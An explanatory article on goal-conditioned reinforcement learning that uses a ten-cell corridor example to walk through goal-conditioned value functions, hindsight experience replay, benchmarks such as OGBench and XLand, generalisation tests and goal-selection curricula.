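# How goal-conditioned and instruction-following agents learn to follow changing goals

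## Goals, commands and policies that take them as input

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program or a robot) uses rewards to learn how to behave "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment" (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, *Reinforcement Learning*). Ordinarily, a designer fixes one task and the agent learns only that task. A goal-conditioned agent receives its task as an input, alongside its observations, so a user can give it a different goal without retraining it. One example is a delivery robot that goes wherever its dispatcher sends it.

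The *goal specification* is the input that defines what such an agent should achieve. A specification that someone gives the agent at run time is a *command*, and a command in natural language is an *instruction*.

### An agent in a corridor

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process. For example, an agent might move along a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. The *state*, s, is the cell the agent is in. It has two *actions*, left and right, which each move it one cell unless an end wall blocks it, in which case it stays where it is. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The *reward*, r, is a number the agent receives at each step. Here it is 1 when the agent arrives at a target cell, say cell 8, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and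 it ends when the agent reaches the target. The *discount*, γ, multiplies the value of a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 now.

A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value function*, V(s), is the discounted future reward the agent can expect from s if it follows that policy. From cell 5 the best policy reaches cell 8 in three steps, so the value of cell 5 is 0.729. (Some authors start discounting a step later and would write 0.81. The convention here, which Park, Mann and Levine (2025) use in *Dual Goal Representations*, discounts by the full distance.)

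When the target can vary, a *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), chooses an action from the current state s and the current goal g. A *goal-conditioned value function*, V(s, g), estimates future discounted reward from s for that goal. For the best policy in the corridor, V(s, g) is 0.9 to the power of the distance between s and g. So V(5, 8) and V(5, 2) are both 0.729, although the two goals require opposite actions.

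What should such a policy maximise? Liu, Zhu and Zhang (2022), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the standard answer, an average over goals:

J(π) = E over g ~ p(g) of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ]

The objective is the policy's total discounted reward, averaged over many runs with goals drawn from the distribution p(g). Suppose the agent always starts in cell 5 and all ten cells are equally likely as goals, with a score of 1 when it starts on its goal. The best possible average is about 0.78. A policy that ignores the goal and always walks right fails on every goal to its left but still averages about 0.41, more than half of the optimum, so a respectable average is weak evidence that an agent follows its commands.

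### From a table to a network

The idea is older than deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG learning (for "distance to goal") for goals that change over time. It keeps a table, DG(s, a, g), of the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent begins with action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each move from s to a new state s′, the agent adjusts the entry:

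DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) DG(s, a, g) + α (1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g))

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent steps right from cell 5 to cell 6 on its way to 8, and the table already holds the correct distance of 2 from cell 6. The entry for (5, right, 8) moves towards 3.

But the step from 5 to 6 is equally informative about cell 9, which is four steps away by that route, and about cell 2, which is five steps away because stepping right was a mistake. The goal affects which action the agent picks but not where the action leads. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling therefore describes updating the entries for all goals after every step, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. With this change, DG learning mastered changing goals with about a tenth of the data needed by ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value Q(s, a)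 of each action in each state for a single reward function. The drawback is the size of the table, which has one entry for every combination of state, action and goal. That makes 200 entries in the corridor, but 400 million in a grid of 10,000 cells with four actions. An entry that has never been updated also keeps its starting value, however much the agent has learned about an adjacent cell.

Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, replaced the table with a neural network, V(s, g; θ), where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. They tried two designs. One joins state and goal into a single input. The other maps the state to a point φ(s) and the goal to a point ψ(g), then combines the points with a simple function. One choice is γ to the power of the distance between φ(s) and ψ(g), which fits the corridor exactly. If both maps place cell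 n at the point n on a line, the output for (5, 8) is 0.9³. Once the network has laid out the cells in order, its values are also correct for pairs of state and goal that never occurred together in training.

Their experiments tested how close a network could come to this ideal in less tidy worlds. In a small grid with deadly lava cells, a network trained on a random half of the possible goals behaved usefully on the other half. A harder test used four connected rooms, with training goals in only three of them. The policy scored about 24% on goals in the fourth room, on a scale where random movement scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100%, so only a little of what it had learned carried over. The gain was larger when the network could practise briefly on its new goals. In one lava grid, it performed well after 1,000 samples, while a network starting from scratch needed 100,000.

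Their paper also distinguishes a new goal from a new task, and much later work relies on this distinction. A new goal changes only the reward, whereas a new task may also change the dynamics, or what the actions do. For example, sending an agent to cell 2 instead of cell 8 gives it a new goal, while swapping its left and right buttons gives it a new task because the same actions now have different effects.

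### What sharing gains and what it costs

The alternative to a shared network is one policy per goal. In the corridor, that means ten networks, each of which has to learn separately that moving right raises the cell number. Liu and colleagues explain that the same weights can usually serve all the goals in one environment because those goals tend to have the same dimension, structure and rule for computing reward.

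The network can be small. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses one that takes four numbers, the coordinates of the agent and of the goal, passes them through two layers of 128 units and returns a single value. It has 17,281 weights however many goals the grid contains. To act, the agent compares the values of the states its actions lead to. In the corridor, at cell 5 with goal 8, it compares V(6, 8) = 0.81 with V(4, 8) = 0.656 and goes right. If the goal changes to 2, the two values swap and the agent goes left, with no change to its weights.

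Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found that training an agent on many goals can be easier than training it on one, even when only one goal matters. Their method, hindsight relabelling, trains the agent on a past attempt as if the goal had been whatever the agent actually achieved.

An agent trained on many goals can also be unreliable on individual ones. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) trained agents on all the goals in a few small environments and tracked success on each. Average success rose and steadied, while success on individual goals swung widely. Chance may account for some of the swings in one environment, a slippery grid. But swings also appeared in a deterministic environment, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, and there the researchers suspect forgetting or some other instability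 in training. A user who wants one particular goal may therefore get a bad policy from an agent with a good average success rate.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on where in the network the goal should enter. Its all-goals network takes only the state as input and outputs values for every goal at once, a modern version of Kaelbling's all-goals update. Matthews and colleagues tested it on Craftax, a survival game, with 512 goals such as collecting wood or crafting a diamond pickaxe. Learning about all 512 at once slowed training by only 34%, while copying each experience once per goal was 264 times slower than that. The all-goals network made progress on hard goals where networks with the goal as an input made little. It often did worse on easy goals, which Matthews and colleagues attribute to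 having to spread its capacity over every goal. Their best agents trained both kinds of network. For the goal of collecting one piece of coal, the all-goals network learned a rough solution first, and its successes became examples for the network with the goal as input. That network had never reached the goal when trained alone, but it ended up the better of the two.

The trade-off applies only to goals on the training list. A network with ten outputs for ten cells has no output for an eleventh, so a network can generalise to new goals only if it takes the goal as an input.

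### Forms of specification

A cell number is about the simplest way to specify a goal. Researchers use several others, and the table below gives a corridor version of each. The agent starts in cell 5 in every row.

| Form | Command | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | 8 | Three steps right |
| Amount of reward | "Collect 1 within 3 steps", where cell 8 always pays 1 | Three steps right |
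| Reward function | A list of ten numbers: 1 for cell 2, 3 for cell 8, 0 elsewhere; the episode ends at the first payment | Three steps right, since 3 × 0.729 beats 1 × 0.729 |
| Formula | "Eventually 2, and after that eventually 8" | Left to cell 2, then right to cell 8 |
| Sentence | "Go to the cell next to the right-hand end" | Three steps right |

Andrychowicz and colleagues extend the idea of a target state by treating a goal as a test that each state passes or fails, so a goal can fix one coordinate and leave the rest open. "Any even cell" is a goal of this sort. Matthews and colleagues point out that many states satisfy an everyday goal such as washing the dishes, and that a single state can satisfy several such goals.

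Liu and colleagues describe policies that take a desired total reward as input, sometimes with a time limit, as in "upside-down" reinforcement learning. Such a command specifies the goal only indirectly. "Collect 1 within 3 steps" doesn't identify cell 8, so the agent has to have learned which cell gives the reward. If the reward moves to cell 2, the same command will send the agent the wrong way. A reward function does identify the rewarded cell, and it includes target states as a special case in which the list of rewards contains a single 1.

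Goals written as formulas can also specify order and time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for conditions over time, can express the command in the table and prohibitions such as "avoid 9 until 2 is reached". The policy then needs more than the current cell, because the right move at cell 5 depends on whether the agent has already been to cell 2.

When goals are given as sentences, similar wording is a poor guide to similar goals, so the agent has to learn which goal each sentence describes. Changing "right-hand" to "left-hand" in the table's instruction moves the target seven cells, from 8 to 1, while a rewording that shares almost no words with the original may leave the target where it was.

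### Three ways for a goal to change

An agent's "changing goal" can mean three things, and a method that copes with one may fail at another.

The goal usually changes between episodes. Andrychowicz and colleagues draw a start state and a goal together, keep the goal fixed for the episode, and draw a new pair for the next one. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), which concerns robot policies that act from images and instructions, formalizes this by treating the state and goal as one larger state whose goal part stays fixed during an episode. The learner needs a policy that covers all of p(g), but it does not have to handle the change itself because each episode starts afresh.

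The goal can also change during an episode. The policy is then written π(aₜ | sₜ, gₜ), with a time index on the goal, as in *Single-Reset Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* (2024). In Kaelbling's 1993 experiments, the goal moved to a random new cell as soon as the agent reached it. Matthews and colleagues also draw a new goal on success, but they mark that point as the end of an episode for the learning algorithm, so each episode still has one fixed goal.

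A policy that looks only at the current state and goal responds to a new goal at the next step and has no memory of the old one, but it can still fail after a switch if its training didn't cover the new pair of state and goal. Suppose every training episode starts in cell 0. All goals then lie to the right, and an agent that learns only from the goals it was pursuing has no reason to learn to go left. If its goal changes from cell 8 to cell 3 when it is in cell 7, it faces a pair it has never practised and may well carry on into the wall. The agent's values can also be wrong if goals can change. V(5, 8) = 0.729 assumes that goal 8 stays in force for three steps. If a user withdraws the goal with probability 0.1 at each step, the expected reward from that goal falls to 0.729 × 0.729, or about 0.53. In an instruction switch, a user replaces a robot's instruction in the middle of a task, so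 the robot must also deal with whatever it has half finished.

Finally, the distribution p(g) can change during training, often by design. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the pairs of start and goal that the agent practises while keeping its final task fixed, and Matthews and colleagues command only goals that the agent has already come across. In other cases the designer does not know the eventual goals. *CuES* (2025), which concerns agents built on language models, distinguishes between the goals an agent can generate from its environment for training and the unknown distribution of goals it will have to serve. The list of goals can also grow, as in the continual-learning setting that Schaul and colleagues had in mind for their networks.

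When the distribution of goals shifts, the agent's weights have to keep changing. An agent that moves on to cells 0 to 4 after long practice on cells 5 to 9 must learn to go left without getting worse at going right. It also needs *plasticity*, the ability of a network to keep learning from new data or new targets. Freezing the weights after training is sensible when goals change between or during episodes, but here it would stop the agent from learning the new goals.

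### What makes a specification learnable

An exact specification can still be useless for training. In this section, a form of specification is *learnable* if the agent can get a useful training signal for it and what the agent learns carries over when the target changes.

Andrychowicz and colleagues give an example where the goal is precisely specified but the learning signal is missing. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target row. With 40 bits there are over a trillion possible rows, and beyond that length a standard algorithm will in practice never receive a reward other than −1. In their experiment, a standard deep Q-network without relabelling solved the task only up to 13 bits.

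Carry-over to new goals can fail even when the signal is plentiful. If the ten cells of the corridor are labeled with arbitrary code words instead of numbers, an agent trained on nine of them can learn to reach all nine without learning which cell the tenth word refers to. With numbers, it could guess the tenth cell's position if its training goals were varied enough to show that larger numbers lie further right. Learnability therefore depends on the training goals as well as the format. If the goal is cell 8 in every training episode, a network can earn full reward while ignoring g.

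## What counts as a new goal and how success on it is measured

An agent generalises to a new goal if it can achieve that goal without having practised it. Goals can be new in several ways, and success with one kind of new goal is weak evidence of success with another. For example, suppose a robot arm slides objects along a rail marked in centimetres. Each training command names an object (a red cube, a red ball or a blue ball) and a position (0, 20, 40 or 60). The table lists five ways a new command can differ from the training commands.

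| What is new | Test command | What training covered |
|---|---|---|
| A value between trained values | "Red cube to 30" | The object, and positions on both sides |
| A combination of known parts | "Blue cube to 20" | Blue things, cubes and position 20 |
| A longer task | "Red cube to 20, then blue ball to 40" | Each half separately |
| A wording | "Shift the crimson block to the 20 mark" | The same goal in other words |
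| A symbol or object | "Green cube to 20" | Everything except green |

Suppose the arm's network receives the position as a number and the object as an arbitrary code, with 1 for the red cube, 2 for the red ball and 3 for the blue ball. It can probably handle "red cube to 30", because the right movement lies between two it has learned. But it has no basis for handling code 4, the blue cube, because nothing in its training connects 4 with blue things or cubes. If the network instead receives colour and shape as separate inputs and each position as an arbitrary code, the arm has a chance with the blue cube but can only guess where position 30 is.

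An *out-of-distribution goal* is one whose kind, combination or length did not occur in training. *Compositional generalisation* means carrying out new combinations of familiar parts. A new value between trained ones is usually the easiest novelty to handle. A value outside the trained range, such as 80 on the rail, is harder, as the fourth room was for Schaul and colleagues' agents. A new wording expresses an old goal. The arm cannot learn what a new symbol such as "green" means from training on the rail, so that knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier training on captioned images.

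### Controls for a sound test

Suppose the arm succeeds on 60% of its new commands. To interpret that number, a tester first needs a baseline policy with the same network and training that never receives the goal. Its score shows how often the arm can succeed without knowing the goal, as with the corridor policy that always walked right. If the baseline scores 55%, the commands account for very little of the 60%.

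The test scene should also allow several goals. If a red cube is the only object on the rail, the agent can infer most of its command from the camera image. If a cube and a ball are both within the arm's reach, the tester can change only the command and check whether the behaviour changes to match. An agent that infers its goal from the scene would fail this test.

A failure can also have several causes. An arm that fails on "blue cube to 20" may have misinterpreted the command, it may be unable to grip that cube, or something may be blocking the rail. One check is to train a copy of the agent directly on the test goal. If the copy also fails, the original's failure is not evidence of poor generalisation.

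Results also depend on luck, because training starts from randomly chosen weights. Researchers therefore repeat training with several *seeds*, the numbers that fix those random choices. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026), one method steered a simulated humanoid through a large maze in 62% of attempts on average, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. With a spread that wide, the success rate from a single run could be far from the average.

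### OGBench

The humanoid maze comes from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for *offline learning*, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and cannot try anything out. It has eight types of environment and 85 datasets. In the mazes, the agent controls a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid. In other tasks, a robot arm stacks cubes, opens locked drawers or presses buttons to solve a puzzle, and there is also a drawing game. The recordings contain no rewards and no labels showing what the behaviour was meant to achieve. A goal is a complete state of the environment.

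Each OGBench task has five fixed pairs of start and goal, which vary slightly from attempt to attempt. The score is the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the five pairs and usually over eight seeds. Earlier researchers often tested on a single goal. In one ant maze with a single test goal, implicit Q-learning scored 64% and quasimetric RL scored 37%. In the same maze with OGBench's five goals, implicit Q-learning scored 34% and quasimetric RL scored 75%. The recordings also changed, since the older ones were tailored to the single goal, so the number of test goals may not explain the whole reversal.

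Even an average over five goals can hide large differences between them. On a 20-button puzzle, Jeon and Lee report a score of 20% for one method, with no visible spread between runs. A method that always solved one of the five goals and never solved the others would get the same result.

OGBench's most direct test of generalisation concerns *stitching*, or joining pieces of different recordings. Suppose one recording in the corridor runs from cell 0 to cell 4 and another from cell 4 to cell 8, and the test is to go from 0 to 8. The start and the goal are both familiar, but the pair is new and the journey is longer than any in the data. The best possible values for any start s, intermediate state w and goal g obey

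V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

With γ = 0.9, each half of the journey has a value of 0.656, so the whole journey has a value of at least 0.656 × 0.656 ≈ 0.43. An algorithm that learns only from state-goal pairs within one recording has no example of starting at cell 0 with cell 8 as the goal. If it also pairs states with goals from other recordings, it can work backwards from the goal. It learns a value for cell 4 from the second recording, uses the first recording to give cell 3 nine-tenths of that value, and continues back to cell 0.

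In the stitching datasets for the mazes, each recording covers at most four maze cells, and an agent may have to join up to eight recordings. The table compares how two methods perform in the ant mazes with these short recordings and with long ones. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) uses one policy to choose an intermediate state and another to move towards it. Contrastive RL (CRL) estimates how well the recorded behaviour itself would reach the goal.

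| Maze | HIQL, long recordings | HIQL, short recordings | CRL, long recordings | CRL, short recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 96% | 94% | 95% | 53% |
| Large | 91% | 67% | 83% | 11% |
| Giant | 65% | 2% | 16% | 0% |

Park and colleagues attribute the difference to HIQL estimating the best behaviour that the data could support, which may combine several recordings, while CRL evaluates the behaviour in the recordings. That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary implicit Q-learning also estimates the best behaviour and scored only 7% in the large maze with short recordings, below CRL.

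*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a score of 88.3% on the giant maze with short recordings, where the best earlier score it cites is 1.0%. The method groups states from different recordings by *temporal distance*, the smallest expected number of steps from one state to another. It then searches for a route through a graph of these groups, so it does not have to learn a policy for choosing intermediate states. Newer papers do not always include the strongest earlier result in their comparisons. The best score on the same task in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is 9.0%, so its comparison cannot have included the graph method's reported score.

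Planning over a map works less well when moves have uncertain results. Some OGBench mazes contain teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. Recordings of lucky trips make a teleporter look like a good shortcut. HIQL's score with long recordings drops from 91% in the large ant maze to 42% in a maze of the same size with teleporters. To address this, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) judge each step on their map by all the places it might lead and discard steps that could strand the agent (*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*).

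On the benchmark's longest tasks, Jeon and Lee report success rates of 93% for the humanoid in the giant maze and 87% for a puzzle with 24 buttons. Their method repeatedly splits each recorded journey in half until only single steps remain. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first, then multiplies them to get values for longer ones, while a second training objective joins pieces of different recordings. In the original OGBench results, the best score for the humanoid in this maze was HIQL's 12%. But Jeon and Lee used datasets of 100 million to a billion steps, and HIQL reached 25% with that much data, so the new method does not account for the entire gain. Arranging eight cubes remains very hard, with a success rate of 15% for the best method and 5% for theirs.

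OGBench covers new pairs of start and goal, new combinations and longer tasks. It does not include new wordings or symbols, or goals with rules about order. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tests goals with such rules, using unfamiliar logical formulas.

### Practice goals in XLand

In offline learning, the recordings limit what an agent can practise, but an agent that gathers its own experience can choose its practice goals. Two DeepMind projects tested how much that choice matters.

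*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a family of simulated 3D worlds with one or more other players. Goals are logical combinations of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent's input includes its goal and a first-person image but not the reward, so it has to judge for itself whether it has succeeded.

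To filter the practice tasks, the researchers had the current agent and a policy that acted at random each play ten episodes of every candidate task. The agent trained on a task only if the agent rarely scored high, the agent usually beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. For example, one setting of the thresholds would reject any task on which the agent earned more than 450 of the 900 available points in any episode. The researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and changed the thresholds over time by replacing weaker agents with altered copies of better ones. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks.

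The test set had 11,746 tasks, made by pairing 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven sets of co-players. The researchers also designed 42 tasks by hand, including Capture the Flag. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and found that the agent failed them because they were impossible. Some, for instance, required the agent to make an opponent hold an object.

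Earning "some reward" is easy, however, because a single rewarded step out of 900 is enough. The random policy in the filter is also a weaker control than a trained goal-blind policy, which might learn to keep rearranging objects and so reach many goals by chance. Stooke and colleagues also used a more demanding measure, on which the agent scored at least 82% of a reference level on nine tasks out of ten. Because the best mixture of previously trained agents set that level, the score doesn't show how close the agent is to perfect play.

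The second project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), added rules that transform objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules were hidden, so the agent, AdA, had to experiment. It attempted each task several times, keeping its memory between attempts while its weights stayed fixed. Its score on a single attempt measured generalisation, and its improvement with further attempts measured adaptation.

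The team divided AdA's rewards by those of a copy that had trained further on the test tasks, to allow for differences in difficulty. On 1,000 new tasks, extra attempts improved AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. People could solve some tasks that AdA could not. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which hardly ever happened in training. An agent can therefore do well on a thousand new tasks drawn from its training distribution and still fail on one that needs an unfamiliar kind of step.

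### Choosing goals by learning progress

XLand's filter looks at how well the agent is doing now. An alternative is to look at how fast its performance is changing. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, sets out a standard version. The algorithm keeps an estimate, E(g), of recent progress on each goal g and chooses the next practice goal with probability

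p(g) ∝ exp(|E(g)| / T)

where the temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours goals with large changes. Suppose a corridor agent's success rate has stayed at 100% for cell 6 and at 0% for cell 9, has risen by 0.2 for cell 8, and has fallen by 0.1 for cell 2. With T = 0.1, cell 8 gets about 61% of the practice, cell 2 about 22%, and the other two about 8% each. Mastered goals and hopeless goals get little time. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, a goal that the agent is forgetting comes back into practice.

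Estimates of learning progress are unreliable until an agent has attempted a goal repeatedly, because a lucky success in the first few attempts looks like progress. *TEACH* (2025) uses a related signal and favours goals on which the policy's learning progress has varied most over recent steps. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead estimates how difficult each goal is. It also criticises earlier methods for testing their agents on one fixed goal, since finding a good route to one goal need not produce an agent that can reach many.

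Learning progress alone is a poor guide, though, when the user wants the agent to reach only one distant goal. If an agent in the middle of the corridor is improving equally fast on cells 3 and 7, learning progress gives no reason to prefer 7, even when the target is cell 9. *DISCOVER* (2025) addresses this by choosing practice goals that lead towards the target. Once the agent reaches the chosen goal, it acts at random for the rest of the episode, which can take it slightly further than it has been before.

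### More goals, more variety or better order?

The evidence that selection helps is fairly strong. When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter and left the rest of the training unchanged, the score that their agent reached or exceeded on nine tasks out of ten fell by about 65%. The Adaptive Agents Team found that two automatic selection methods did much better than choosing tasks at random. One was a filter like XLand's. The other kept an archive of tasks with high estimated *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. It did better than the filter, especially when the agent had many attempts. The team used one seed for each of these comparisons, reasoning that results varied little between seeds.

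A filter that discards impossible and trivial tasks saves practice time even if the order of the remaining tasks doesn't matter. To separate the effect of selection from the effect of order, researchers could save the tasks that a filter accepted and train a second agent on them in shuffled order.

Jeon and Lee's experiments come closer to isolating the effect of order. When they reversed their method so that it learned long journeys before short ones from the same recordings, success in the giant humanoid maze fell from 93% to 18%. But learning short journeys first does not guarantee success. A simpler scheme that moved from short journeys to long ones in stages reached at most 39%, while a related method with no fixed order reached 54%. These experiments concern the order in which a network learns from recordings, which may matter for different reasons than the order in which an agent pursues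 goals.

The number of goals is harder to separate from their variety. The Adaptive Agents Team found that agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained on 200 million, and that the larger of two networks gained more from the bigger pool. But that pool also had ten times as many games and more than twelve times as many worlds, so the number and variety of tasks rose together.

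OGBench gives clearer evidence that variety helps, at least in the situations that the data cover. Park and colleagues varied the amount of random error in the expert movements they recorded. On the simplest cube task, an agent trained on suitably noisy movements succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 6% for one trained on perfect movements. Perfect movements leave out the states that an agent gets into when it makes a mistake. But variety in the training goals did not always help. Policies usually did better when their goals came from later in the same recording than when the goals were random states from the whole dataset, except on the datasets of short pieces and of random exploration.

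## Learning from goals the agent missed

An agent learns little from a practice goal that it never reaches. Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 0 with the command "9" and has nine steps per attempt. If it moves at random, as an untrained agent does, it succeeds only by going right nine times in a row, a 1 in 512 chance. Every other attempt brings a reward of 0 at every step, whether the agent finishes in cell 8 or never leaves cell 0. An algorithm that compares actions by the rewards that follow them can't distinguish these attempts.

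An agent that set out for cell 9 but ended up in cell 3 has still found a way to reach cell 3. Hindsight experience replay (HER), which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses such failed attempts as training data.

### One failed attempt, relabelled

Suppose the agent visits cells 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and finally 3. HER handles the attempt in four steps:

1. It stores each of the nine moves with the original goal, 9. All nine rewards are 0.
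2. It looks up a goal that the final state satisfies, which here is 3.
3. It stores the nine moves again with goal 3 and recalculates the rewards. The last move now earns 1.
4. It trains the network on a random mixture of both versions and of moves from earlier attempts.

The agent now has a success to learn from. Going right from cell 2 reaches the goal in one step, so its value for goal 3 becomes 0.9. Going right from cell 1 leads to a cell with a value of 0.9, so its value is 0.81. Going left from cell 2 has a value of only 0.729, because the agent then needs two more steps. Once these values converge, the agent takes the direct three-step route, even though the only path it has seen took nine steps.

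The agent learns to reach cell 9 gradually. A network that has learned to go right for goal 3 will probably go right more often for goal 9 too, so later attempts end in cell 5 or 6, and those cells become the next relabelled goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the goals get harder as the agent improves, without anyone having to arrange them.

Like Kaelbling's all-goals update, relabelling works only if the goal has no effect on where the agent's actions lead. If a door between cells 2 and 3 opened only when the command was 9, the relabelled attempt would show the agent walking to cell 3 under the command "3", when the door would have been shut. Matthews and colleagues add that the algorithm must be able to work out the reward for any goal, each goal must be either achieved or not, and a rule must give the goal each state achieves. The learning algorithm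 must also be *off-policy*, or able to learn about one way of behaving from actions chosen under another, because an agent heading for cell 3 would not have wandered like this one.

### What the 2017 experiments found

In the bit-flipping task, relabelling raised the longest row the agent could solve from 13 bits to 50. In the main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to push a box across a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target beyond the arm's reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was close enough to its target. A standard algorithm for continuous movements solved none of these tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states brought only some progress with the puck. With HER, the same algorithm solved all three almost perfectly.

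The usual remedy for rare rewards was to *shape* them, for instance by rewarding the agent for every centimetre the box moved towards its target. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several simple versions, but all failed, with and without HER. Some agents learned to leave the box alone because they pushed it clumsily and lost reward whenever it moved the wrong way. More elaborate shaping can work, but it requires a designer who knows the task well.

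The choice of replay goals also mattered. The simplest rule uses the final state of the attempt as the goal. A better rule gives each move several goals, drawn at random from states the agent reached later in the same attempt. In the corridor, the first move from 0 to 1 might get goals 1, 2 and 3. This was the only rule that came close to perfect results with the puck, and it worked best with four or eight extra goals per move. With more than eight, performance fell because too little of the training data still had its original goal.

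The researchers then ran the lifting policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five attempts. After they retrained it with random errors of about a centimetre in the positions it received, it succeeded in all five. The sample is very small, but it shows that a policy trained only on sparse rewards in simulation could work on a physical robot.

*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) points out that HER gets examples only for goals on the path the agent took. The attempt that wandered to cell 3 gives no examples for cells 4 to 8, so the network has to extrapolate. The problem is worse when the goal concerns an object. If the gripper never touches the box, the box ends where it started, and the relabelled goal was already satisfied before the agent moved. In *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards* (2026), Romio, Melchiades and colleagues therefore add relabelled goals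 based on the gripper's own position, so that the agent also learns to reach places where it can touch things. Their agent builds its behaviour from reusable sub-behaviours, called options. With the extra goals, it succeeded in up to 90% of attempts at robotic manipulation, compared with under 11% for ordinary HER.

### Targets that move

HER relabels an attempt with a fixed target, so if the real targets move, the agent practises the wrong problem. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *DHER*, found that ordinary HER could even make learning worse in this case. Their method, Dynamic HER, creates a successful example from two failed attempts by combining the agent's path from one with the target's path from the other.

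| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A: agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attempt A: target | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Attempt B: agent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attempt B: target | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The agent misses the target in both attempts. But the agent in attempt A and the target in attempt B reach cell 3 at the same time step, so the algorithm can combine A's agent movements with B's target movements and store the result as a successful interception. This is a fair example only if the target's movements don't depend on what the agent does. If B's target had been fleeing from the agent, it would have taken a different path in attempt A.

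Fang and colleagues tested the method on a version of the game Snake and on simulated arms that had to reach a point moving in a line or a circle, or push a block to a moving point. They also transferred policies to physical robots. In all these tasks the target follows a rule, so the agent can learn to anticipate it, but a user who changes their mind halfway through an attempt follows no such rule.

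### Goals made of several conditions

When a goal has several parts, one attempt can count as a success in many ways, and the choice matters a lot. Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025), in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, compared three choices on planning puzzles, where a goal is a set of simple conditions. Suppose the goal is a tower with block 1 on block 2, 2 on 3, and 3 on 4. An attempt ends with block 2 on block 3 and, elsewhere, block 5 on 6 and 6 on 7.

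| Relabelling rule | New goal |
|---|---|
| Full state | Every fact about the final arrangement, including which blocks have nothing on top |
| Part of the original goal | Block 2 on block 3 |
| Same pattern with other objects | Block 5 on 6, and 6 on 7 |

The full-state goal can be harder than the original because it specifies irrelevant details. The second rule keeps the largest part of the original goal that the attempt achieved. The third rule, which Ståhlberg and Geffner call *lifted* relabelling, replaces the named blocks with variables, so any tower of three counts as practice at building towers of three.

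The agents trained on small puzzles and were tested on larger ones. In the tower puzzles, for example, they trained with 2 to 14 blocks and were tested with 20 to 50. Across 1,500 test puzzles of various kinds, agents trained by relabelling with part of the original goal solved 82.4%, compared with 78.6% for lifted relabelling and 51.0% for full-state relabelling. LAMA, a well-known planning program that searches for a solution to each puzzle, solved 80.8%. The agents' scores come from the best of ten training runs for each kind of puzzle, chosen on separate validation puzzles, so a typical run would do worse.

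Neither of the two better rules works well on every task. In a maze task, the goal was a single location, so it had no smaller part to achieve. Relabelling with part of the goal produced no successes over ten runs and 120 hours, while lifted relabelling, which could substitute any location the agent had reached, solved every test maze. Both rules did badly on a delivery task in which a truck must take all the packages to the same place, one at a time. Random behaviour almost never delivered two packages to one place, so hardly any attempts could be relabelled as larger successes, and the agents typically learned to deliver only one package.

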